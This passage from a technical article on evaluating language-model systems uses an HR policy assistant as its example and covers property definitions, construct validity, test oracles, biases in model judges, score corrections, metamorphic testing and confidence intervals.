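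The privacy requirement does not involve D. Its set contains only functions that reveal nobody else's data for any input in X, including inputs carefully composed by a malicious employee. No sample of harmless answers can prove that the assistant has this property, though a single leak shows that it doesn't. An average would be misleading because an assistant that leaked data in response to one ordinary question in 10,000 would score 99.99%, yet at 5,000 questions a month it would leak about once every two months.

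The definition fits language models imperfectly. A function gives one output for each input, but a model may answer the same question differently each time, as Cybenko and colleagues acknowledge. Testers can handle this by replacing B(x) with the probability of a correct response to x, estimated from repeated trials. Properties that don't concern responses are harder to fit in. TEL'M lists training efficiency as an example property, but two models could give identical responses even if one cost ten times as much to train. Response time has the same problem, so testers have to state such requirements separately.

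### Simple, compound and higher-order properties

Accuracy is what Cybenko and colleagues call a simple property, because testers can score each response by itself and average the scores. To measure a compound property, such as sensitivity to rewording, testers have to compare the responses to a set of related inputs. Suppose a tester writes 100 questions in a formal and a casual version, and the assistant gets 90 right in each version. The tester can't tell from the 90% accuracy whether the wording mattered. The assistant may have failed on the same ten questions both times, in which case the wording made no difference to whether it was right. Or it may have failed on ten formal questions and a different ten casual ones, so that success on 20 of the 100 questions depended on the wording.

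Sensitivity to small changes in the input is sometimes correct. If an employee changes "I've worked here for 12 months" to "11 months", the answer may have to change. Testers therefore need to specify which changes to the input should matter. In the most detailed example from Cybenko and colleagues, the task is to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even or odd number of 1s, so changing any single digit changes the correct answer.

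They trained small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on this task and tested them for monotonicity. Monotonicity, another compound property, holds here if accuracy never rises as the strings get longer. For models trained on strings of 8 to 45 digits, the results were compatible with monotonicity. For a model trained only on strings of 8 to 15 digits, the larger of their tests implied that at least 3.7% of its responses would have to change for the property to hold.

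Cybenko and colleagues also classify properties by order. Testers can determine a first-order property directly from the responses, such as whether a system adds 25 and 48 correctly. For a higher-order property, they need a test oracle that may itself make mistakes. Deciding whether a passage supports an answer about parental leave takes judgement, so the 90% requirement is a simple, higher-order property. Whether that support holds after rewording is a compound, higher-order property.

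### From a broad concept to a measuring instrument

Using the notation requires already knowing what B(x) should record. TEL'M gives little help with turning a vague idea such as "good advice" into a rule for scoring answers. Social scientists have long had this problem with concepts such as democracy and ideology, and in *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluators of generative AI should learn from them. The paper adapts a four-level scheme by the political scientists Adcock and Collier. A background concept is the whole range of meanings people attach to an idea. A systematized concept is an explicit definition that connects the idea to observable things. Measurement instruments are the procedures and materials for obtaining scores, such as instructions for human annotators, and the measurements are the scores themselves.

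Wallach and colleagues' main example is text that demeans social groups. Evaluators choose the groups and list language patterns that demean them, such as comparing people to animals. They then write instructions for annotators, who count the patterns in a system's outputs. Members of the groups can object to the list before the counting starts. People with disabilities, for instance, might point out that the list should include calling them "inspirational". Wallach and colleagues separate the definition from the instrument partly to make such objections possible, since few people outside the technical team can find a questionable definition in scoring code.

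Even "correct with support" can be interpreted in more than one way. Suppose 475 of 500 answers give the right entitlement and 460 cite a passage that supports them, but only 445 do both. The assistant scores 95% on entitlements, 92% on support and 89% on both. It misses the target only because the company requires both in the same answer. Someone who didn't know about that requirement could report either of the higher figures in good faith.

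*A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024) extends the same scheme beyond the concept. It puts every measurement task in the form "measure the [amount] of a [concept] in [instances] from a [population]". The company would measure the proportion (amount) of correct, supported answers (concept) in the assistant's replies (instances) to questions from ordinary use (population). In TEL'M's terms, D describes the population, B records the concept, and the amount is the average of B over D.

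Each of the four parts needs a definition. An annotator who sees only the reply "Yes, 12 weeks" can't tell whether it is correct, so an instance must include the question as well as the assistant's reply, and probably the employee's contract type. The population matters just as much. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that evaluators will vastly overestimate how common a problem is in typical use if they sample from red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. If hostile prompts get the assistant to invent a rule in 40 of 200 attempts, employees won't necessarily see invented rules 20% of the time. But hostile prompts are the right way to test for privacy leaks, because even a single leak is unacceptable.

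Chouldechova and colleagues admit that their template doesn't help anyone choose a measurement task or decide what to do about the result. A company could fill in all four parts perfectly and still measure something unimportant.

### When a formal property misses the construct

Over-reliance on the hypothetical school chatbot, the example Schwartz and colleagues use for CIRCLE, is a good test of the formal approach. A tester trained on TEL'M might propose the property that at least 95% of the chatbot's quizzes cover the required material, but that property doesn't measure over-reliance.

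No other set of functions from prompts to responses would capture over-reliance either. Two schools could use the same chatbot and send it the same requests, but teachers at one might read every quiz before handing it out while teachers at the other hand them out unread. The function and all its properties would be the same at both schools, but only the second would be over-relying on the chatbot. Schwartz and colleagues distinguish a system's primary effects, which are its immediate outputs, from its secondary effects on what people do with those outputs. Over-reliance is a secondary effect. A more accurate chatbot might make it worse by giving teachers fewer reasons to check.

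A tester could widen the boundary of the system under test to include the teacher. The input would then be a lesson to prepare, and the output would be the quiz that students receive, plus a record of whether the teacher reviewed it. The formal definition applies again, but D now covers teachers as well as prompts, and recruiting 200 teachers is much harder than sending 200 prompts.

Even the behaviour that Schwartz and colleagues chose to observe, how often a teacher reviews the quizzes, may not measure the construct accurately. A teacher who glances at each quiz for five seconds would count as reviewing it. Another who has carefully read a hundred good quizzes and now samples one in ten would appear to rely on the chatbot too much, although her approach may be sensible.

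### Construct validity in published benchmarks

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score is evidence for claims about the concept the test is meant to measure. Wallach and colleagues list several ways to examine it. Convergent validity requires the score to agree with other sound measures of the same concept, so the assistant's test score should roughly match the result of an independent audit by personnel officers. Discriminant validity requires the score not to vary with something unrelated, such as answer length. Predictive validity requires the score to predict related events, such as how many leave requests the department later has to correct.

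In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well benchmark designers deal with such questions. They searched 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model screened out most of those. From the remainder, 29 expert reviewers selected and assessed 445 papers that introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one.

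The reviewers found a definition of the concept in 78.2% of the papers but judged 47.8% of those definitions contested, as with "harmlessness", so only about two papers in five had a widely agreed definition. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took all their questions from readily available datasets. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% presented evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

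These figures describe how researchers design and report benchmarks, so they don't show how many scores are misleading. A benchmark may be valid even if its designers never argued that it was. The judgements were also somewhat subjective. When reviewers assessed 46 papers twice, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The review also largely leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at these conferences. Still, only very large errors would turn 16% into a respectable figure.

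Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, to show that a benchmark's validity depends on what it is claimed to measure. They consider GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on school mathematics. They are less comfortable treating it as a measure of "logical reasoning", because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. They recommend measuring such components separately. For the policy assistant, that would mean testing whether it interprets the question correctly, finds the passage and applies the rule, as well as scoring the final answer.

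The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to define the construct before testing, partly because the definition limits what they can claim afterwards. If the company defines its construct as "correct, supported answers to questions that the documents cover", a score of 93% doesn't justify claiming that the assistant "understands employment policy".

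### Requirements and quality attributes in software

Software engineers make similar decisions when they write requirements. A functional requirement describes what a program must do, such as calculate a leave balance, and a quality attribute describes how well it must do it, such as how quickly or securely. In NIST's outline for a TEVV standard, organisations define their objectives, derive requirements from them and then build a process to check whether they have met the objectives.

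Liang's version for language-model systems uses a registry that would look familiar to a software engineer. Each requirement has an identifier, an owner, a risk level, a threshold and a review date. Liang groups the measures under functional utility, factual grounding, safety and security, robustness, operational quality and business value. These groups cover response time and cost, which the set-of-functions definition leaves out.

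A functional requirement for a leave calculator, unlike the assistant's 90% requirement, normally has no D. A wrong balance for people hired on 29 February is therefore a defect even if the company employs only one of them. Software reliability engineers have a counterpart to D called an operational profile, which describes how often users perform each operation. They can count operations fairly easily when a program has a menu of thirty, but this is harder for the policy assistant because employees can type anything into it.

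The assistant can stay within its 10% allowance for errors while failing one group of employees completely. If agency staff ask 8% of the questions and the assistant gets all of them wrong, it can still reach 92% overall by answering everyone else correctly. The company could prevent this by requiring 90% for each group, though it would need enough questions from each to measure accuracy reliably.

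### Models with no single task

All of this assumes that testers know the task and can describe D. The developer of a general-purpose model can't do either very well. People use the same model to write code, plan meals and draft complaints, and the mix changes with new features and fashions. Testers who don't know D can't tell whether even a precise claim such as "correct on 95% of inputs drawn from D" is true. TEL'M largely avoids this problem by concentrating on models for specific domains.

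One reply is to give up on generality when deciding whether to deploy a system. In *Benchmarks as Microscopes*, Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) call for tests in constrained settings where domain experts can state what a system may and may not do. They also want evaluators to generate fresh test cases and make the tests easy for customers to run with their own models and rules. They cite a case in which a Canadian court held Air Canada liable for a bereavement discount that its chatbot had promised against company policy. They doubt that general benchmarks could have predicted this failure, whereas someone who had the airline's policy could have tested for it. They only presume that the chatbot used a GPT model, but their argument doesn't depend on that.

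This reply works well for the policy assistant, because the company doesn't need to know how the model performs on poetry. It helps the model's developer much less. The developer has to decide whether to release the model to people whose purposes nobody can list, and can test a hundred constrained uses and still learn little about how the model will perform in others.

Developers can instead treat a general ability as a construct and measure it with several benchmarks at once. Mathematical reasoning, for example, has many benchmarks but no agreed population of problems. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) tests such collections for convergent and discriminant validity. If models that do well on one mathematics benchmark also tend to do well on the others, and the pattern distinguishes mathematics from other abilities, there is better reason to think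 the benchmarks together measure something general. The combined results help developers compare models, but they don't provide an error rate for any particular use. Keller, Steed and Bergman's *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* lists as an open question how well measures of general problem-solving predict performance on specific tasks. For now, the company can reasonably use general scores to choose which three models to try, but not to conclude that any of them meets the 90% requirement.

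A shifting distribution is easier to handle than an unknown one if testers report results for each group of inputs. Suppose the assistant answers 96% of full-time employees' questions correctly and 78% of part-time employees' questions. If part-timers ask 30% of the questions, overall accuracy is 90.6%, and the assistant passes. If their share rises to 50%, the company can calculate without another test that accuracy falls to 87%. It can also calculate a range for overall accuracy when some questions are untested. If 5% of next year's questions concern a new benefit that nobody has tested, and the assistant keeps its 90.6% on the rest, overall accuracy must lie between about 86% and 91%. The range widens as the share of untested questions grows, and for a general-purpose model they may make up most of the traffic.

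Reweighting doesn't work if the answers within a group change, or if the system itself changes what people ask. Wallach and colleagues point out that evaluators can't simply replay conversations from an existing system to test a new one, because what a user types depends partly on the previous reply. They mention simulated users as an increasingly common alternative, but evaluators would have to check that these behave like real ones. Even a realistic simulation of the first week might soon be out of date. If the policy assistant handles simple questions well, employees may start asking it the complicated ones they used to take to the personnel office, and its accuracy could fall without any change to the model or the documents.

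## Scoring outputs without a certain right answer

The company has defined a correct, supported answer, but someone or something still has to decide whether each reply meets the definition. Software testers call this the oracle problem. Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, trace the term "test oracle" to a 1978 paper by William Howden. Researchers have since automated much of the production of test inputs, but have made less progress on checking the outputs. A program can generate a million leave requests overnight, but they are of little use if a personnel officer has to work out the right leave balance for each one.

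Barr and colleagues compare real oracles with an imaginary one, the ground truth, that always gives the right verdict. An oracle is sound if every output it accepts is correct, so an unsound oracle lets faults through. It is complete if it accepts every correct output, so an incomplete oracle raises false alarms. Most oracles do at least one of these, though comparing a leave calculator's output with the correct answer, 14, does neither.

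Oracles also differ in where the verdict comes from. A specified oracle relies on a formal description of what the program should do, while a derived oracle relies on something like an earlier version of the program. An implicit oracle detects behavior that would be wrong in any program, such as a crash. If none of these is available, a person has to judge. Barr and colleagues found 694 publications on oracles from 1978 to 2012, but only 56 dealt with the lack of an automatic oracle, which is the usual situation when testing a language model.

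Testers have no formal description of a helpful answer to check the policy assistant against, and an earlier version is a poor standard because good answers vary in wording. The assistant rarely crashes when it is wrong, and its wrong answers read much like its right ones. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* points out that many failures of AI agents are visible only in the record of their intermediate steps, so even a correct reply can hide a fault. Suppose the assistant looks up the salaried policy for a warehouse worker and tells her that she gets 10 days of sick leave, which her union agreement also happens to give her. An oracle that checks only the reply will accept it, but the assistant may give her a wrong answer when she asks about carrying leave over.

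### Answer keys and programmatic checks

The easiest oracle to run is an answer key with exact matching. If the question is "How many days of sick leave do I get in my first year?" and the key is 10, a program can score thousands of replies in a second and always score the same reply the same way. But it will reject "two working weeks". If the tester relaxes the rule to accept any reply containing "10", the program will also accept "You get 5 days, rising to 10 after a year."

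Testers can compare whole sentences instead. Cybenko and colleagues mention BLEU, a formula that scores a text by how many short runs of words it shares with a reference answer. "You are entitled to carry over five days" and "You are not entitled to carry over five days" share most of their words, so a wrong answer can get a high score. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem, but the questions employees ask about leave are open-ended.

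Programs are better at checking narrow facts about a reply, such as whether the cited passage exists, whether it covers the employee's type of contract, whether it contains the number in the answer, and whether the reply came within five seconds. None of these checks establishes that the answer is right. For example, the passage may contain the number 10 only in a sentence about jury duty. A search for colleagues' names would catch "Maria is on sick leave" but miss "I can't discuss her medical leave", which reveals the same thing. Programmatic checks are most useful as a filter. A reply that cites a nonexistent passage fails without anyone needing to read it, and replies that pass go on to a person or a model.

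### Human raters

A human rater can tell that "two working weeks" means 10 days, and can spot a reply that is literally true but misleading, such as one that tells an employee he may carry leave over without mentioning that the deadline is tomorrow. To make raters more consistent, testers give them a rubric, a list of specific questions to answer about each reply. For the policy assistant, the questions can come from the company's definition of a correct, supported answer.

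Even with a rubric, raters get tired, rely on memory instead of opening the document, and interpret borderline cases differently. Earlier research cited in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found that people vary widely in how they judge summaries. Testers can measure the disagreement by giving some replies to two raters, but raters who agree can both be wrong, since two officers who have never read the union agreement may accept the same wrong answer.

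### When the labels are wrong

Answer keys and human grades both contain mistakes, and we can calculate how much those mistakes matter. For questions with a yes-or-no answer, such as "Can I carry this leave over?", let p be the share of the assistant's answers that agree with the labels, q the share of labels that are correct, and r the assistant's true accuracy. TEL'M would class accuracy measured this way as a higher-order property, because the oracle can be wrong.

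With only two possible answers, the assistant and the label agree when both are right and also when both are wrong. Let a be the share of questions on which both are right. Then only the label is right on q − a of the questions, and both are wrong on p − a. The remaining share, 1 − p − q + a, consists of questions on which only the assistant is right. Adding up the questions that the assistant got right gives

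r = a + (1 − p − q + a) = 2a + 1 − p − q.

The tester may know p and q but doesn't know a. None of the shares can be negative, so a is at least p + q − 1 and at most the smaller of p and q. For p and q of at least 0.5, it follows that

p + q − 1 ≤ r ≤ 1 − |p − q|.

If p = 0.90 and q = 0.95, the true accuracy is between 0.85 and 0.95. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have wrong labels, and the assistant agrees with 900 of the labels. If those 900 include all 50 wrong labels, the assistant answered only 850 questions correctly. If all 50 wrong labels are among the 100 disagreements, and the assistant answered those 50 questions correctly, it got 950 right. A company with a 90% target can't tell from this score whether the assistant meets it.

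Cybenko and colleagues derive the same range. They then add that if the errors of the model and the labels are independent, r = pq = 0.855. This formula does not follow from their stated assumption. With independent errors, the assistant and the label are both right on a share rq of the questions and both wrong on (1 − r)(1 − q), so

p = rq + (1 − r)(1 − q),

and solving for r gives

r = (p + q − 1) / (2q − 1) = 0.85 / 0.90 ≈ 0.944.

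The true accuracy is higher than the measured 0.90, but TEL'M's formula, which multiplies p by q, gives a lower figure, 0.855. An assistant that is usually right will usually be right where the label is wrong, so it loses a point it deserved on most wrong labels. If its true accuracy were 0.855, it would agree with only about 82% of the labels, not the measured 90%. The formula reduces the number of agreements to allow for wrong labels, but does not add back the disagreements where the label was wrong.

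When a question has many possible answers, two independent mistakes will rarely match, so p is roughly rq. TEL'M should therefore estimate r by dividing p by q, which gives about 0.947, instead of multiplying them.

The assistant's mistakes and the mistakes in the key are often not independent, because a confusing rule can mislead both the assistant and the officer who wrote the key. Shared mistakes push the true accuracy towards the bottom of the range. To narrow the range, a company can ask a second officer to recheck some of the labels. The officer should recheck a random sample of the agreements as well as the disagreements. If the officer rechecks just the disagreements, the score can only go up, because wrong labels that the assistant matched are never found.

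### Model judges

Many testers now ask another language model to grade replies. This judge receives the question, the reply, a rubric and perhaps the approved passage, and returns a verdict. Like a person, it can accept "two working weeks" and notice a missing deadline, but it costs far less. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) reports tests in which five judges released in 2026 cost between $0.31 and $7.28 per 1,000 judgments.

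How much model judges agree with people depends heavily on the task. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* cites 2025 research by Szymanski and colleagues, which found that they agree with domain experts only about two thirds of the time on work that needs expert knowledge. In *AppellateGen* (2026), a benchmark of appeal court judgments, four legal experts checked a model judge on 50 cases. Agreement on whether a model had correctly predicted the appeal's outcome was 0.45, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the other criteria, the correlation between the judge's rankings and the experts' ranged from 0.45 for consistency with the facts to 0.77 for consistency with the verdict. The paper describes the agreement as robust, but it seems rather low for deciding whether any single judgment is sound.

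Questions of taste can be just as hard. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' replies. When GPT-5.2 judged Claude Opus 4 against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it agreed with 82% of the votes for Claude and 64% of the votes for Gemini. For Claude against Qwen3-235B, the figures were 64% and 50%, not much better than chance. Each pair of figures comes from only about 40 to 50 votes, and a second person might not have agreed with those votes either. Checking a leave rule against a passage should be easier than guessing which reply a stranger liked, but the company would need to confirm this by comparing the judge with its own personnel officers.

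Model judges also respond to things that shouldn't matter. Lukassen and colleagues took pairs of answers in which one was known to be better, changed something irrelevant, and counted how often the verdict changed. They subtracted the changes that occurred when they sent the same prompt again. Swapping the order of the answers, which tests for the best-known bias of model judges, changed 37 and 21 verdicts in 100 for two judges from 2024, but at most 6 for the five judges from 2026.

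Other biases have changed direction or persisted. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored padded answers higher, while all five newer judges marked down a better answer when it was padded. Emotional tone and invented citations affected the newer judges as much as the older ones. Where both answers were correct and one was clearer, the newer judges chose the clearer one 94% to 98% of the time, but only 77% to 84% of the time after these changes. Some of this drop may reflect sound judgement, since a model wrote the emotional versions and may have made them less clear, and marking down an invented citation is reasonable.

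The improvement may not extend to every kind of judge. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that the order of answers still affects judges that handle images as well as text, that padding affects them even more, and that they tend to favour their own outputs. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted verdict instead of writing text. These cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the newer language-model judges, but all eight had a position bias.

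A tester can look for such biases before trusting a judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses pairs of answers that deserve a tie, so any consistent preference is a bias. For the policy assistant, the tester could take 50 correct replies about bereavement leave, write a warmer version of each with the same facts, and see whether the judge's grades change. Running each comparison in both orders deals with position bias but doubles the number of comparisons.

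Adding a second judge is of limited help if it shares the first judge's weaknesses, because their agreement is then weak evidence that they are right. The typed decision models and the newer language-model judges tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.95 between the effects of individual prompts on the two groups.

### Correcting a judge's score

A company can correct the overall score a judge gives without improving the judge, as long as people also grade a small sample. Suppose the judge grades 4,000 of the policy assistant's replies and accepts 87.2%. Personnel officers grade another 200, chosen at random, without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge accepts 171 of the 180 replies the officers find correct and rejects 14 of the 20 they find incorrect. Its sensitivity, the share of correct replies it accepts, is 95%, and its specificity, the share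 of incorrect replies it rejects, is 70%.

The Rogan-Gladen correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests, uses these two rates. The judge's score s combines the correct replies it rightly accepts with the incorrect ones it wrongly accepts:

s = r × sensitivity + (1 − r) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true accuracy gives

r = (s + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.872 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.88.

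If sensitivity and specificity both equal q, this becomes the formula for independent label errors.

Prediction-powered inference is simpler. The judge accepted 177 of the 200 replies in the small sample, or 88.5%, while the officers accepted 90%. The judge's score was 1.5 points too low, so adding 1.5 points to its 87.2% on the large sample gives 88.7%. A refined version, PPI++, starts from the officers' 90% and adjusts it by only part of the difference between the judge's scores on the large and small samples, using a smaller part when the judge is less informative.

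| Method | Estimated accuracy | Approximate 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 87.2% | ±1.0 points |
| Officers alone | 90.0% | ±4.2 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 88.0% | ±5.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 88.7% | ±3.9 points |
| PPI++ | 89.3% | ±3.3 points |

The estimate from the judge alone has the narrowest margin, but that margin covers only sampling error, not the judge's mistakes. Someone who relied on this estimate would conclude that the assistant had missed its 90% target, which none of the other estimates supports.

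In this example, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives a less precise estimate than the 200 human grades alone. The officers found only 20 incorrect replies, so the estimate of specificity is rough, and dividing by 0.65 magnifies the error. As the sum of sensitivity and specificity falls toward 1, the level of guessing, the divisor approaches zero and the correction becomes useless. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend the correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* but found the same problem. On Chatbot Arena, none of the seven judges they tried was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to be more precise than human grades alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

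Chen and colleagues prove that when the human-graded outputs are a random sample, prediction-powered inference is at least as precise as Rogan-Gladen in large samples. In their Chatbot Arena comparisons, 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen. The number being estimated must lie between 0 and 100, so a 96-point interval is almost uninformative.

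Rogan-Gladen's advantage is that it still works if the human-graded sample contains an unusual share of incorrect replies, as long as the judge's two error rates are the same as in the large sample. The company could therefore estimate specificity better by having the officers grade extra replies that are likely to be wrong. Prediction-powered inference needs a human-graded sample that is representative of the large one. In a simulation, Lee and colleagues held true accuracy at 50% and varied accuracy in the human-graded sample from 25% to 75%. Prediction-powered inference became biased, while Rogan-Gladen did not.

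When comparing models, it is risky to assume that a judge has the same error rates for each one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this with biology questions whose answers are known. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but a judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. A Rogan-Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval well away from zero. The judge's error rates differed between the models because it was particularly bad at recognising Gemma's wrong answers. PPI++ with separate human labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, at about 15 points.

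A company that compares two versions of its assistant should therefore have people grade a sample from each, even if the judge hasn't changed, because a new prompt might produce mistakes that the judge misses more often. Both corrections also assume that the officers' grades are correct. If the officers overlook the union agreement, the corrected score will include their mistake.

### Metamorphic relations

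Testers can sometimes find faults without knowing the right answer. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a program that calculates sines. Few people know the sine of 12, but it must equal the sine of π − 12. If the program's results for the two differ by more than rounding error, it has a fault. A rule like this, which states how outputs should relate when the input changes in a known way, is called a metamorphic relation. Chen and colleagues introduced the term metamorphic testing in a 1998 report.

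The tester identifies a relation that should hold, picks ordinary test inputs, changes each one according to the relation, and compares the outputs. The relation needn't be an equality. For example, adding a word to a search query should never increase the number of results.

Several relations suit the policy assistant, and testing them requires no labeled answers. Rewording a question or adding an irrelevant detail, such as the weather, shouldn't change the entitlement the assistant states. If longer service never reduces leave under the company's rules, the assistant should never report fewer days for an employee with 60 months of service than for one with 59. If the tester removes the only passage that covers jury duty, the assistant should refer questions about jury duty to the personnel department instead of answering them.

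CheckList, which Ribeiro, Wu, Guestrin and Singh published in 2020, made similar tests popular in language processing. It uses three kinds of test. The first are simple tests with known answers. The second are invariance tests, in which a change to the input should leave the output the same. The third are directional tests, in which the output should move in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. For instance, adding "I hated the food" to a restaurant review shouldn't make a program rate it as more positive. In a user study, practitioners with CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs. Lukassen and colleagues' bias tests are mostly invariance tests applied to judges.

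Hyun, Guo and Babar (2023), in *METAL*, built a framework that generates metamorphic relations for language models from five templates:

- **Equivalence:** the output stays the same after a harmless change to the input.
- **Discrepancy:** the output changes when the meaning of the input changes.
- **Set equivalence:** every output in a set matches the original, for instance when the same text comes with different statements about who is asking.
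- **Distance:** two outputs, or the times taken to produce them, differ by no more than a set threshold.
- **Set distance:** every output in a set stays within a threshold of the original.

The researchers developed 13 ways of altering a text, such as swapping characters, replacing words with synonyms, removing sentences or stating the user's demographic group. Combining these with the templates produced 273 relations covering robustness, fairness, consistency between repeated runs, and response time. The relations applied to six tasks, ranging from detecting toxic language to summarising text. Robustness accounted for 240 of the relations, because each task had ten alterations and the researchers produced each alteration in four ways, one using ordinary code and three using language models. They applied the relations to 900 texts and sent about 42,000 requests to each of three models: Google's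 PaLM, GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small version of Llama 2.

The models generally violated fewer robustness relations when choosing a category than when writing free text. Llama 2 violated 99% of the relations on summarisation. In question answering, stating the user's gender, age, race or orientation led to a violation about 90% of the time across the three models.

For free text, the framework calculated how similar two outputs were in meaning and counted a violation if the similarity fell below 0.6, so that last figure doesn't show that 90% of the answers were unfair. Two good answers with different content could fail this test, while two that differ only in saying 12 weeks or 15 weeks might pass, even though that difference is the one that matters for the policy assistant. Comparing outputs needs an oracle too, and for leave questions a program that extracts the number of days would probably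 be better than a general measure of similarity.

The alterations can also go wrong. One turned "What's really bad for the body but people keep doing it?" into "What's truly regretful for the dead body simply people go along set it?" A model that answers these two questions differently is not making an error. Hyun and colleagues therefore multiplied each relation's violation rate by a score for how well the altered text preserved the original. By this measure, changes to characters worked best for classification and changes to words worked best for generated text. Their score again depends mostly on calculated similarity, so a change from 12 to 11 months of service might score well even though it alters the entitlement. A person should read at least a sample of the altered questions.

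In ordinary software, a violated relation reveals a fault, but in a language-model system it can also occur by chance. Suppose the policy assistant answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 90% of trials, however the employee words it. A tester who tries two wordings once each will get different answers 18% of the time. To detect an effect of wording, the tester needs to check whether answers differ more often between wordings than between repeated trials of the same wording. Hyun and colleagues measured variation between repeated runs but reported it separately from the violation rates. PaLM's answers to repeated questions hardly varied, so chance probably doesn't explain its violations in question answering, but it may explain some of the other models' violations.

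Hyun and colleagues deliberately left correctness out of their framework, and metamorphic relations are a poor substitute for it. An assistant that applies the salaried policy to every warehouse worker, however they word the question, will pass every rewording test. A relation that changes "I'm on a salary" to "I work in the warehouse" and expects a different answer would expose the fault, but a tester would have to know already that the two groups have different rules to write it.

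## From scored outputs to a statistical claim

The company's tester has drawn 400 questions at random from those that employees recently asked and the approved documents cover. Personnel officers accept 372 (93%) of the assistant's answers as correct and supported. But the 90% requirement applies to all expected questions, and a different 400 would probably have given a different score. The tester therefore has to work out how far the assistant's accuracy on all expected questions could be from 93%.

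Testers usually express this as a confidence interval. If a tester drew many samples and calculated a 95% interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true accuracy. The company can claim that the assistant meets its requirement if the whole interval lies above 90%. The calculations below treat the officers' verdicts as correct, so mistakes in those verdicts would add uncertainty.

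### Hoeffding's inequality

Cybenko and colleagues base TEL'M's confidence intervals on Hoeffding's inequality. Let N be the number of independently drawn questions, μ the true accuracy and ε the margin of error. Then

Pr(|score − μ| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − 2e^(−2Nε²).

The tester sets the right-hand side equal to 1 − α, where α is the acceptable chance of being wrong, and solves for N:

N ≥ ln(2/α) / (2ε²).

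At 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and ln(2/α) is 3.689. For a margin of 0.10, N must be at least 3.689 / 0.02 = 184.4, so the tester needs 185 questions. For a margin of 0.05, N must be at least 3.689 / 0.005 = 737.8, or 738 questions. A figure caption in TEL'M mistakenly gives 738 as the sample size for ε = 0.10, perhaps because an interval of ±0.05 is 0.10 wide. A tester who relied on the caption would grade four times as many answers as necessary.

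Halving the margin quadruples the number of questions needed. At 95% confidence, a margin of five percentage points takes 738 questions and a margin of one point takes 18,445. Raising the confidence has a much smaller effect. At a margin of five points, going from 95% to 99% increases the number from 738 to 1,060.

The company already has its 400 answers, so the tester solves for ε instead:

ε = √(3.689 / 800) = 0.068.

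The interval runs from 86.2% to 99.8%. The company can't claim 90% on this basis, even though the assistant scored 93%.

Hoeffding's interval is wide because it has to be valid for any kind of score between 0 and 1, at any sample size and any true accuracy. That makes it useful when officers award partial credit. When scores are only right or wrong, the tester can get a narrower interval by taking into account the variance of a single score, which Hoeffding's inequality does not use. This variance is p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy, so it is 0.25 at an accuracy of 50% but only 0.065 at 93%.

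### The Wilson interval

The Wilson interval does use it. With p̂ for the observed score and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two limits are

[p̂ + z²/(2N) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/N + z²/(4N²))] / (1 + z²/N).

For 372 correct answers out of 400:

1. The centre is (0.93 + 0.0048) / 1.0096 = 0.926.
2. The margin is 1.96 × √(0.000163 + 0.000006) / 1.0096 = 0.025.
3. The interval therefore runs from 90.1% to 95.1%.

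The interval's centre is slightly below 93% because the formula works almost like adding two right and two wrong answers to the sample. This adjustment keeps the interval sensible for scores near 0% or 100%.

The company can now claim at least 90%, but with 371 correct answers instead of 372, the lower limit would have been 89.8%.

### Questions that share a topic

Both methods assume that the questions are independent. But suppose the tester drew the sample in two steps, first choosing 40 topics, such as jury duty or carrying over leave, and then taking ten questions on each. If the assistant misreads the jury duty policy, it may get most of those ten questions wrong together. The tester then learns less from a second wrong answer about jury duty than from a wrong answer on a new topic.

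Statisticians measure this overlap by the correlation ρ between scores within a group. A value of 0 means that questions on the same topic are no more alike than any others, and 1 means that the assistant gets all ten right or all ten wrong. Suppose ρ is 0.1. With an average of 93%, this corresponds to true accuracies that vary between topics with a standard deviation of about eight points, which seems quite plausible. The calculation then goes as follows:

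1. The design effect, the factor by which grouping increases the variance, is 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9.
2. The effective sample is 400 / 1.9, or about 210 independent questions.
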